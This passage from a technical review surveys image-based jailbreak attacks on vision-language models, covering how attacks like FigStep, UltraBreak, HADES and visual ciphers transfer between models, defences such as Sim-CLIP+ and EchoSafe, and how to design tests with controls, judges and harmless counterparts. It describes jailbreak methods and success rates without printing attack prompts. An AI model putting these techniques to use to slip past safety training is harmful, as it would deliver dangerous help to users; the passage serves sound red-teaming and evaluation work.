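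They argue that images act like changes to a model's internal representations because the projection layer differs from one model to the next. The vectors just after this layer differed between every pair of models they compared. Attacks did transfer when they skipped the layer and computed them directly on those vectors. Text attacks computed on two vision-language models also transferred, with success rates on other models ranging from 0% to 100%. These findings all concern models with a projection layer and may not apply to single-network models such as Chameleon.

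The argument does not extend to every picture. Developers train each projection layer to convey what an image shows, so any model that can read the word "poster" in a picture should interpret it in much the same way. Gupta and colleagues did not test generated pictures, but the results for IDEATOR fit this explanation. Its attacks made with MiniGPT-4 succeeded on 82% of requests to LLaVA, 88% to InstructBLIP and 75% to Chameleon. A model that can interpret the picture may still refuse the request. *StructBreak* reports that attacks like FigStep have become much less effective on recent models such as GPT-5, partly because developers have added defences against them.

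### What UltraBreak changes

UltraBreak is a gradient-based attack designed to work for many requests and on many models. It looks for a pattern that still works when the image is moved, turned or resized, which discourages patterns that depend on the details of one model. It also accepts any answer close in meaning to the wanted one, rather than requiring exact words. The resulting image contains visible shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because many models learn to read text and recognise patterns, so the attack may succeed by becoming more like a typographic image.

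A single image was computed on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested on others. The figures below are success rates in per cent, and the rows for open models average five models. SafeBench is the question set from the FigStep study.

| Target and requests | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, SafeBench | 40.6 | 71.1 |
| Open models, AdvBench | 6.0 | 52.2 |
| Open models, MM-SafetyBench | 35.1 | 58.5 |
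| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The results on open models are good evidence of transfer. UltraBreak also changes the typed text, so part of the gain could come from the wording, but Cui and colleagues tested the text without the image. On AdvBench, the text alone succeeded on 91% of requests to LLaVA-1.6, so the image could add almost nothing. On three other models, the text alone succeeded on about 4% of requests on average, and the full attack on about 46%. Two of the five open targets belong to the same Qwen family as the model used to optimize the attack, but the attack also worked on models from other families.

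UltraBreak's lead over generation-based attacks is less clear. On SafeBench, its average attack success rate was 71.1%, compared with 66.5% for FigStep. But these averages include LLaVA-1.6, which answered 80% of the questions without any attack. Without that model, FigStep leads by 71% to 67%. UltraBreak's main advantage is that it can use the same image for every request, whereas FigStep needs a new one each time.

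On the three small commercial models, the gains were 10 to 14 percentage points, on a selection that left out the most harmful requests. The two largest commercial models showed no useful gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with the attack than without it. Judging by the percentages, the test used about 50 requests, so the rise on GPT-5 would be a single request. Cui and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between these models and the model they developed the attack against. In their tests on open models, transfer did improve when that model was larger or the target was smaller, but they lacked the computing power to test the explanation at the scale of GPT-5.

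Li, Cao and colleagues also claim transfer to commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. They compute the noise on a public CLIP encoder, without using the target's weights. With GPT-4 as judge, their attack did best in eight of nine combinations of three open models and three sets of requests. However, the head-to-head comparison uses only 40 requests, and the open models are early ones, including MiniGPT-4. When a request has no picture of its own, the attack starts from a picture synthesised to match the request. This makes it another mixed case, because a success may result as much from the picture as from the noise.

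### Sim-CLIP+ and the limits of pixel robustness

If an attack relies on small pixel changes, a defender can train the vision encoder to ignore them. Hossain and Imteaj did this with Sim-CLIP+, a modified version of CLIP. For each training photograph, they computed an altered copy designed to mislead the encoder, then trained the encoder to produce nearly the same vector for both. An encoder could achieve this by giving every picture the same vector. To prevent that, they held one vector fixed at each step while adjusting the other. The finished encoder replaces the original in an existing vision-language model, and the rest of the model needs no retraining.

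They tested Sim-CLIP+ in two versions of LLaVA, one built on Llama 2 and one on Vicuna. Each cell gives the percentage with the original encoder, then with Sim-CLIP+. The VisualAdv rows give the average toxicity rate of the answers, and the other rows give attack success rates.

| Attack | LLaVA (Llama 2, 13B) | LLaVA (Vicuna, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 28.0 → 15.0 | 34.0 → 19.3 |
| VisualAdv, limit 16/255 | 20.8 → 14.1 | 30.3 → 21.8 |
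| VisualAdv, limit 128/255 | 30.4 → 14.2 | 37.0 → 23.4 |
| HADES, violence | 84.0 → 64.1 | 96.0 → 72.3 |
| HADES, toxic content | 82.0 → 73.3 | 92.0 → 74.0 |

Sim-CLIP+ removed nearly half of the successes on ImgJP, but the test had only 25 requests, so this means three or four fewer successes. Hossain and Imteaj computed the image on MiniGPT-4, which has a different vision encoder from LLaVA, and they don't report how often the same requests succeed without an attack. Such images transferred poorly in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, so some of the original 28% and 34% success rates may have nothing to do with the noise.

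The VisualAdv result on the Llama 2 version is the most convincing, because the testers computed the image on that same model. With the original encoder, the stronger attack raised toxicity from 20.8% to 30.4%. With Sim-CLIP+, the stronger attack made practically no difference. The remaining 14% toxicity may come from the typed prompts, which came from a collection that tends to elicit toxic text. The exact figures need some caution because, in several rows of the original results, more answers count as "toxic" than as having any toxic attribute, which is impossible.

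Hossain and Imteaj report no test in which the attacker adapts by computing a new image against Sim-CLIP+, which is the test that matters for a developer who publishes the weights. The attack images came from models with ordinary encoders, and replacing an encoder can disrupt an image fitted to the old one even if the new encoder has its own weaknesses.

HADES remained effective, with success rates of 64% to 74%. Sim-CLIP+ removed 11% to 25% of HADES's successes, compared with 43% to 46% of ImgJP's. In three of the four HADES comparisons, Sim-CLIP+ also did worse, sometimes only slightly, than JailGuard, a defence that makes altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's answers to them differ.

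The training teaches the encoder to keep what a photograph and its slightly altered copy have in common, including the objects and any readable words, which carry the harmful request in HADES. The encoder still conveyed ordinary content well. On a test of questions about pictures, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.3% in the Llama 2 version and from 54.3% to 55.7% in the Vicuna version. An encoder that still conveys harmless scenes can be expected to convey harmful ones too, which leaves refusal to the language model.

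Hossain and Imteaj tested the full HADES attack, including its computed noise, and Sim-CLIP+ may have weakened the attack mainly by cancelling that noise. In the original HADES study, the noise added about 12 to 18 percentage points on two versions of LLaVA, similar in size to the reductions of 9 to 24 points in this test. But the noise in this test came from MiniGPT-4 and may have transferred poorly, which would have left Sim-CLIP+ little to cancel.

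Another possibility is that the new encoder is worse at reading small text. The attack would then fail because the model could not read the request, and the model would also do worse on receipts and street signs. The tests of ordinary performance, captioning and general questions about photographs, might not reveal this. To separate these explanations, a tester could run HADES with and without its noise on both encoders and measure how accurately each encoder reads harmless text.

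## How to design a test

Testers can distinguish between explanations like these only if they plan the comparisons before sending any requests. They need to decide which answers count as harmful, which samples to use, how many attempts to allow, who will judge the answers and how to test for unnecessary refusals. Some of these choices can change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points, even if the model stays the same.

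### The policy and the harm categories

A written policy defines which answers judges should count as harmful. Without one, a high success rate could mean that the model is unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study that were written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them succeeded without any attack, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

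The harm categories should be independent of the attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only test by MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The test has 24 requests in each of eleven categories, including violent crimes, privacy and hate, and it pairs the same attacks with every category. Each model receives every request in plain form and again as part of an attack, and the same judges assess both answers. The difference between the two rates of unsafe answers is the "resilience gap". Across eight open-weight models, the average rate rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

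For three of the five larger models, the attacks lowered the rate of harmful answers. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Errors by the judges could also explain the drop. Testers can't see such a drop unless they also send the plain requests, so a test with pictures needs to include them.

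### Existing samples or new ones

Testers should use published benchmarks, under their access terms, before generating their own samples. This costs less, allows comparison with other models and creates no new attack material. Candidates include VLSBench, VLJailbreakBench, MM-SafetyBench++ and VE-Safety. The 3,654 samples in VLJailbreakBench are public, while VLSBench is available only to authorised researchers.

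Developers may have trained on public samples, in which case a model can do well on the benchmark and still fail on similar attacks. Partly for this reason, MLCommons keeps its jailbreak attacks secret. It also divides the prompts of its general safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official set. A small private set of new samples makes sense when testers suspect that a model was trained on the public ones, or when no published set covers how people use the model.

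Keeping only the samples that one model fails on can also distort a benchmark's scores. Suppose models A and B each fail on 200 of 1,000 samples, and 100 of those failures are the same. The attack success rate on the full set is 20% for both models. If only the 200 samples that A fails on are kept, the rate rises to 100% for A and 50% for B. Both rates are now far too high, and B looks twice as safe as A when the two are equally safe on the full set.

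Chance adds to the distortion because models usually answer with some randomness. A few of the 200 samples will have succeeded against A by luck and will fail in a repeat test. Testers can avoid these problems by keeping the failed samples, or by selecting samples with models they don't plan to rank. Maple and colleagues screened their requests on several models, which spreads the bias over more models but doesn't remove it.

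### Visual leakage

A benchmark can contain pictures and still test little more than text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, describe a problem they call visual leakage, in which the typed question already states the harmful thing that the picture shows. If a user uploads a film poster and also types the film's title, a model that must not reveal the ending can refuse without looking at the poster. In their definition, a safety judge $J$ labels the text $T$ and image $I$ unsafe, and would give the same label to the text alone:

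$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe}$$

Hu and colleagues checked four older benchmarks with an automated judge. In SafeBench, the question set from the FigStep study, the judge labelled 54.8% of the image-text pairs unsafe. For 54.4% of the pairs, the text alone was also unsafe. The difference was also below one percentage point in the other three benchmarks. With GPT-4o as the judge, the differences ranged from zero to five points.

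In the SafeBench examples that Hu and colleagues show, the typed question repeats the writing in the picture. The typed text in a FigStep attack never names the subject, so they apparently tested FigStep's pictures with more explicit questions. This would explain the otherwise surprising result for SafeBench, because the leakage would come from pairing the pictures with those questions and not from the pictures themselves.

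VLSBench contains 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the risk appears only when it is combined with the image. Hu and colleagues used it to compare safety training on text alone with safety training on images and text. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B. VLSafe is another of the older benchmarks. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers, and in preference training it learns from comparisons between better and worse ones.

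| Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, text only | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuning, images and text | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| Preference training, text only | 90.6 | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| Preference training, images and text | 96.6 | 99.9 | 27.0 |

On the two older benchmarks, text-only training came close to training with images, and in one case beat it. On VLSBench, text-only training was clearly worse. The comparison is cleaner for preference training, which used the same 30,000 examples with and without the pictures, than for fine-tuning, where the two versions used different data.

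Text-only training was more useful on a stronger model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It raised the model's share of safe answers on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%, compared with 78.4% for training with images. Most of the improvement therefore did not require images, even on a benchmark designed to prevent leakage.

Testers who want an attack success rate need to count missing warnings separately from harmful help. In VLSBench, Hu and colleagues count an answer as unsafe if it ignores a danger in the picture, such as children dropping a mixer, and as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning. A model can therefore score low even if no attacker has jailbroken it.

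### Controls that isolate the image

An attack usually changes both the picture and the wording, so its success rate can't show what the picture contributed. Testers can find out by sending the same requests in four other forms:

| Input | In the film example | What the comparison with the full attack measures |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | The plain question about the ending | The effect of the whole attack |
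| Attack text with a blank image | The roundabout question and a white square | The effect of what the picture contains |
| Attack text with a caption | The roundabout question and a description of the poster | The effect of showing the content instead of describing it |
| Attack image with neutral text | The poster and a request to describe it | The effect of the wording |

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used the first control and also sent the plain requests with a harmless, unrelated photograph. Gemma-3-4B gave harmful answers to 6.7% of the plain requests, 4.8% with the photograph and 60% with the CS-DJ attack. Neither the model's compliance with plain requests nor the presence of a picture can explain the attack's large effect. But because the photograph was sent with the plain requests, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attack's picture from that of its wording. The second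 control separates them by keeping the attack text and changing only the picture.

Results are harder to interpret when captions replace pictures. Hu and colleagues tried this on 200 VLSBench samples and concluded that models are safer with captions. The share of safe answers rose from 16.0% with pictures to 22.5% with captions for Qwen2-VL-7B, but fell from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B, even though it refused more often. A caption can also omit a detail or make it more obvious, so testers should check that each caption conveys what matters in the picture.

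Qwen2-VL-7B refused 1.0% of the questions when Hu and colleagues included the picture and 19.5% when they removed it and gave no caption. The questions were harmless by design, so some of these refusals may just have been replies that the image was missing. Testers should read a few answers from each control before interpreting the totals.

### The number of attempts

An attacker can try again after a refusal, so testers should report the success rate for one attempt and for several, and allow the same number of attempts for every attack and for the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack generated 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, while the second generated only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392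 succeeds is 98%.

One study sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2 fifty times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different judges and the 160 requests included some for dating tips. They are still a strong reason to give the plain request as many tries as the attack.

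If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A single *IDEATOR* attempt succeeded 45% of the time. With $p=0.45$ and $K=7$, the formula gives $1-0.55^7$, or 98.5%, but the measured rate for seven separate first attempts was 85%. The formula overestimates the rate because some requests are harder than others. Easy requests succeed on the first try, so further attempts on them add nothing to the total, and the remaining requests have a chance of success well below 45%.

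A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 32 of 100 requests always succeed, and each attempt on the other 68 has a 19% chance. The expected success rate is then 45% after one attempt, 64% after three, 76% after five and 84% after seven. The measured rates were 45%, 64%, 78% and 85%. Other mixes of easy and hard requests could also fit these rates, but this one is plausible because the target model complied with 35% of the plain requests. Testers should record the result of every attempt on every request, because they can't tell from a 45% average how many requests were easy.

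### What a small sample can rule out

Even a test with no successes leaves some risk. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance equals 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. If a category had 24 requests, as in the MLCommons test, and one attempt at each produced no successes, the true rate could still be about 12%. More attempts on the same 24 requests would reveal more about those requests but little about others in the category.

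In the study by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, FigStep had no success in 312 answers from GPT-4o, but its true success rate could still be almost 1%. At a rate of 1%, a persistent attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The individual scores are more reassuring, because none was above 0.011, far below the 0.5 that counted as a success.

Detecting a difference between two attacks takes more data. With 313 requests sent under both conditions, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 6 to 10 percentage points. They estimate that a replication would need 830 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

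### The judge

Before judging the answers, testers should find out which requests reached the model. In the same study, the provider's filter blocked all 313 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition, 41.5% in another and 4.2% in a third. The attack success rate of zero in the first condition therefore doesn't measure the model's own refusals. A block counts as a successful defence when the test covers a whole service, but testers should report it separately.

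The easiest way to judge an answer is to search it for refusal phrases such as "I can't help". Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because an answer can avoid these phrases and still be useless to an attacker. Mu gives no figure for how often phrase matching gives the same verdict as human judges. Toxicity filters have a similar weakness, since a harmful answer can be polite.

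Most recent studies use a model as the judge. Mu compared six such judges with human labels on two sets of text-only answers, one of 400 that included refusals and one of 330 without outright refusals. The table gives the percentage of answers on which four of the judges agreed with the human labels, along with results from other studies.

| Judge | How it decides | Agreement in Mu | Agreement elsewhere |
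|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into parts and scores each | 92.3 and 95.2 | – |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 89.5 and 93.0 | 80.0 in Chen, Dawoud and colleagues |
| HarmBench | Uses a classifier trained for the task | 88.3 on the first set | 82.0 in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) |
| JailbreakBench | Gives one overall verdict | 85.5 on the second set | – |

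JADES did best on both sets. Its developers created the first set, which may have favoured it, but the developers of a competing judge created the second. StrongREJECT and HarmBench agreed with people less often in the other studies, which used different answers and, for StrongREJECT, a different underlying model. Testers therefore can't rely on a published agreement figure and should check the judge on a sample of answers from their own tests.

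Simple agreement can also overstate how good a judge is. Only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every answer a failure would agree with people 78% of the time. JailbreakBench reached 85.5%, but people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.594 for StrongREJECT in the study by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues and 0.638 for HarmBench in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*.

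Judges can also make different errors on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The models look 14 points apart although they are equally safe. Testers should therefore check the judge separately for each model and each attack.

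All these figures use human labels as the reference, but people sometimes disagree. Three annotators labelled Mu's first set with an agreement of 0.823 on a scale similar to kappa. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 0.86 for three people who labelled 100 answers from the second set. Human review is slow, so it is sensible to have a structured judge such as JADES or StrongREJECT score everything and people check a random sample. When successes are rare, people should read every answer that the judge flags. Even a false positive rate of 3.9%, the lowest Mu found for any judge, would produce about 12 false successes in 300 harmless answers. In a test such as VLSBench, the judge also needs the picture, because the text alone doesn't reveal the danger.

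### Harmless counterparts

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Hu and colleagues tested a method called textual unlearning, which trains a model to avoid harmful answers. After this training, more than 99% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on SafeBench and VLSafe were safe, but the model scored zero on two tests of ordinary ability because it mostly repeated itself.

Each attack sample should therefore have a harmless counterpart in the same form. If an attack puts its request in a picture as a list heading, the counterpart should do the same with a harmless request, such as one for the ending of a film. A model that refuses both is reacting to the form of the input. This comparison would also help explain why some models in the MLCommons test became safer under attack. Testers should report both the attack success rate and the share of counterparts the model refuses,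 since a defence can improve one while worsening the other.

Some published sets already include such comparisons. MSSBench pairs the same harmless instruction with a safe scene and an unsafe one, and MOSSBench measures how often models refuse safe requests.

### Handling samples and outputs

A successful test produces working attacks and harmful answers, so testers should decide in advance who may see them and when to delete them. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues publish the judge's score for each request but not the answers. They keep selected images and full answers in a separate archive with controlled access. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, templates and code, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

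No tester should generate images of child sexual abuse, even to keep in a restricted archive. Such images are illegal in many countries, and Hu and colleagues reviewed their images to exclude them.

Testers who restrict access can still let others check the results by publishing an identifier for each request, the model version, the outcome of every attempt, the judge's score and whether a filter blocked the request. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier researchers had not logged enough detail for their data to be reanalysed.

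## What tests of recent models have found

In tests from 2025 and 2026, attacks with pictures succeeded on 0.6% to 97.5% of requests, depending on the model and the attack. FigStep and other early attacks rarely work on OpenAI's newer models, but they still work on some models from other developers.

### Samples that had already beaten one model

VLJailbreakBench, the benchmark from the *IDEATOR* project, has 3,654 image-text pairs based on 916 harmful requests. MiniGPT-4 generated the base set, which has one pair per request, by attacking LLaVA-1.5. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the challenge set, which has three pairs for almost every request, by attacking GPT-4o Mini. In both sets, the project kept pairs that had succeeded against the attacked model.

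The project then tested 11 models, using the commercial versions available in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had also helped to refine the challenge set, judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for seven of the models.

| Target model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.85 | 72.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63 | 71.44 |
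| Qwen2-VL | 35.04 | 71.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38 | 66.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 14.85 | 50.22 |
| GPT-4o | 8.52 | 46.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09 | 19.65 |

GPT-4o Mini has the worst score on the challenge set partly because every pair in that set had already succeeded against it. It matched Llama 3.2 11B on the base set but did 22 percentage points worse on the challenge set. Selection doesn't explain the whole increase in attack success, because success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rose, from about 1% to 20%, and the pairs weren't chosen for their effect on that model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a much stronger attacker than MiniGPT-4, so its pairs were probably harder to resist.

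In the final test, 28% of the challenge pairs failed against GPT-4o Mini, although they had worked on it before. Random variation in the answers or a change in the model or the judge could explain this.

The averages also combine very different topics. On the challenge set, seven of the 11 models did worst on political requests. Attacks on that topic succeeded 94% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 64% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 35% for illegal activities on GPT-4o. Chouldechova and colleagues found in another set that usage policies often don't clearly forbid answering political requests, so the rates for the topics a defender's own policy covers are more useful to them than the average.

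### Safe and unsafe versions of the same request

*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, March 2026) introduced MM-SafetyBench++, which pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts. The researchers made the counterparts by changing harmful requests in six categories of the original MM-SafetyBench as little as possible. For example, they paired a request for help evading taxes with one for legal ways to pay less.

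The test also replaces the old drawings with more realistic generated scenes. One version uses the scene alone, and another adds the key phrase, written in the scene. GPT-5 mini judged whether each model refused the unsafe request and answered the safe one, and it rated the quality of both responses from 0 to 5.

If $r$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $a$ is the share of safe requests that it answers, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

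$$\frac{2ra}{r+a}$$

In one category, a version of LLaVA-1.5 with extra safety training refused all the unsafe requests but answered only 3.1% of the safe ones. It scored 6.0%, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 51.6%. Across all six categories of the test without writing, that version and a similar one refused every unsafe request and answered at most 4.6% of the safe ones.

The next table shows the percentage of unsafe requests refused, first with the scene alone and then with text added. Higher percentages are better.

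| Category | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 85.6 → 100.0 | 80.4 → 96.9 | 29.9 → 38.1 | 4.1 → 5.2 |
| Fraud | 75.3 → 100.0 | 64.9 → 95.5 | 19.5 → 29.9 | 0.0 → 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 43.1 → 73.4 | 37.6 → 47.7 | 13.8 → 25.7 | 7.3 → 10.1 |

When the scene contained writing, GPT-5 refused between 97.6% and 100% of unsafe requests in every category except sexual content, and it still answered at least 99% of safe requests. Without the writing, it failed to refuse about a quarter of fraud requests and more than half of sexual content requests. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, came within about ten points of GPT-5 on illegal activity and fraud, but its answers to safe requests scored about 2.7 for quality, compared with 4.9 or more for GPT-5.

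Text in the image therefore made these models safer, whereas in 2023 it had been the most effective part of the original MM-SafetyBench attack. Zhang, He and colleagues also ran the original benchmark on several models, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time with a drawing and 66.1% of the time with text. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were almost equal, at 22.7% and 25.1%. One likely explanation is that newer models treat harmful words in an image much like typed ones, but have to infer what the user means when the image has no words.

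The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5, which could have biased its ratings in that model's favour. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so any bias should affect the quality scores more than the refusal rates. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, where 1 means both put the answers in the same order.

The paired requests also show whether a defence makes a model refuse safe requests. AdaShield adds an instruction to examine the image and the request carefully. On Qwen2.5-VL, it raised refusals of unsafe requests about illegal activity from 29.9% to 78.4%, but lowered the share of safe requests answered from 100% to 62.9%. EchoSafe, the study's own method, has the model write short safety lessons after each request and consult the most relevant ones later. With EchoSafe, the model refused 83.5% of the unsafe requests and answered 95.9% of the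 safe ones.

EchoSafe was less precise on MSSBench, where Qwen2.5-VL's score on the safe half of the chat test fell from 96.7% to 66.2%. MM-SafetyBench++ may suit EchoSafe particularly well because the method can collect lessons from many similar requests in the same category. A real service receives more varied requests, few of them harmful.

### Pictures that supply the missing information

In most of the attacks described so far, the picture hides something that text could have expressed. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, describe this as using the image as a wrapper. Extracting the writing or describing the picture in words reveals the harmful request.

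They contrast this with an image that the answer depends on. Suppose a user uploads the assembly diagram for a bookcase and asks, "In what order do I fit these parts?" The model can't answer without the diagram, and a caption such as "a bookcase in twelve parts" doesn't help much because it doesn't show how the parts connect. A diagram of something dangerous can supply missing information in the same way, even if neither the picture nor the question contains a forbidden word.

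VE-Safety, their benchmark from March 2026, contains 440 such cases. To qualify, a case has to meet three conditions:

- A text-only model can't give the harmful answer from the question, however someone rephrases it.
- A vision-language model can give the answer when it has the picture.
- A text-only model still can't give it with a written description of up to 512 tokens, or word pieces.

The third condition depends on the length limit. "Text cannot carry it" means that a few hundred words are not enough, though a longer description might be for some diagrams.

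The images in VE-Safety are real diagrams, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical pictures, so a plain VE-Safety request is not a generation-based attack. Zhang, Ge and colleagues also combined the cases with FigStep, which is a generation-based attack. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on 320 test cases.

| Target model | Direct request | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
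| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 33.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.2 | 44.4 |

On GPT-5, FigStep and the direct request each succeeded in two of 320 cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, FigStep succeeded in 36 cases and the direct request in 31, a difference that could easily be chance. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, FigStep clearly helped, succeeding in 78 cases compared with 27 for the direct request.

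FigStep fails on GPT-5, but the results don't establish why. Zhang, Ge and colleagues suggest that advanced systems filter the text in images. However, GPT-5 resisted the direct requests just as well, so it may simply refuse harmful requests in any form.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a target and the judge. An answer counted as a success only if it gave specific, usable instructions drawn from the picture. On a sample of 400 conversations, the judge agreed with the consensus of nine people 92.3% of the time on whether the answer was unsafe, and 88.5% of the time on whether the harmful content was usable. A model that misreads a diagram can't give such instructions, so some of the low attack success rates may reflect poor understanding rather than good refusals.

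The study's own multi-turn attack succeeded in 46.3% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.8% against GPT-5.

### The same request as a picture and as text

In a study published in May 2026, Azulay and colleagues compared visual and textual versions of attacks on six models, using requests from the HarmBench collection. With five attempts per request, their visual cipher, which replaces the words of a request with symbols, succeeded on 40.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for the textual version. With one attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%.

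The gap was smaller for the other models. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for one attempt and then for the best of five.

| Target model | Visual cipher | Textual cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.1 / 40.9 | 4.4 / 10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 / 8.2 | 1.9 / 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.2 / 14.5 | 7.5 / 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6 / 97.5 | 74.8 / 89.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.3 / 87.4 | 58.5 / 84.9 |
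| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.9 / 86.2 | 70.4 / 86.8 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 159 requests. If so, the difference on GPT-5.2 with five attempts is 13 successes versus 9, which is too small to prove much.

Azulay and colleagues also compared three other visual attacks with text versions. Across all four attacks, they report 23 such comparisons with five attempts. The visual version was more effective in 11 and the text version in 12. Visual riddles were less effective than textual ones on all five models tested with both. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 39.6% of the textual riddles and 13.8% of the visual ones, whereas with the ciphers it complied more often with the visual version.

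Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures. Their cipher result for Claude Haiku 4.5 supports this, but their comparisons as a whole don't show that pictures are generally more dangerous than text. Models misunderstood the visual riddles more often than the textual ones, and Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

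Several older attacks were tested on the same models. On all six models, the MM-SafetyBench method worked better with a drawing of the subject than with writing. With five attempts, for example, drawings succeeded 48.7% of the time and writing 33.3% on Qwen3-VL-235B, compared with 10.8% and 5.7% on GPT-5.2. This agrees with the finding from MM-SafetyBench++ that harmful writing now tends to make models more cautious.

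FigStep is an exception on some models. It succeeded on 45.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, more than the visual cipher did, and on 49.1% of requests to Qwen3-VL-235B. It succeeded on only 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2.

As a possible mitigation, Azulay and colleagues ran a small text classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on the models' answers. It flagged most of the harmful answers obtained with the visual cipher and rarely flagged refusals. The classifier doesn't need to decode the picture, because the harmful answer is in ordinary language. However, refusals are an easy test for false positives. A provider would also need to know how often the classifier flags useful, harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

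### What developers have published

None of these four studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced in September 2026. Results for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence about the newer models, because developers change the safety training between versions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists text and images as inputs and text as output, so image-based attacks are relevant to the model. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and others from people trying to break the model. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer requests unnecessarily and does better in severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request.

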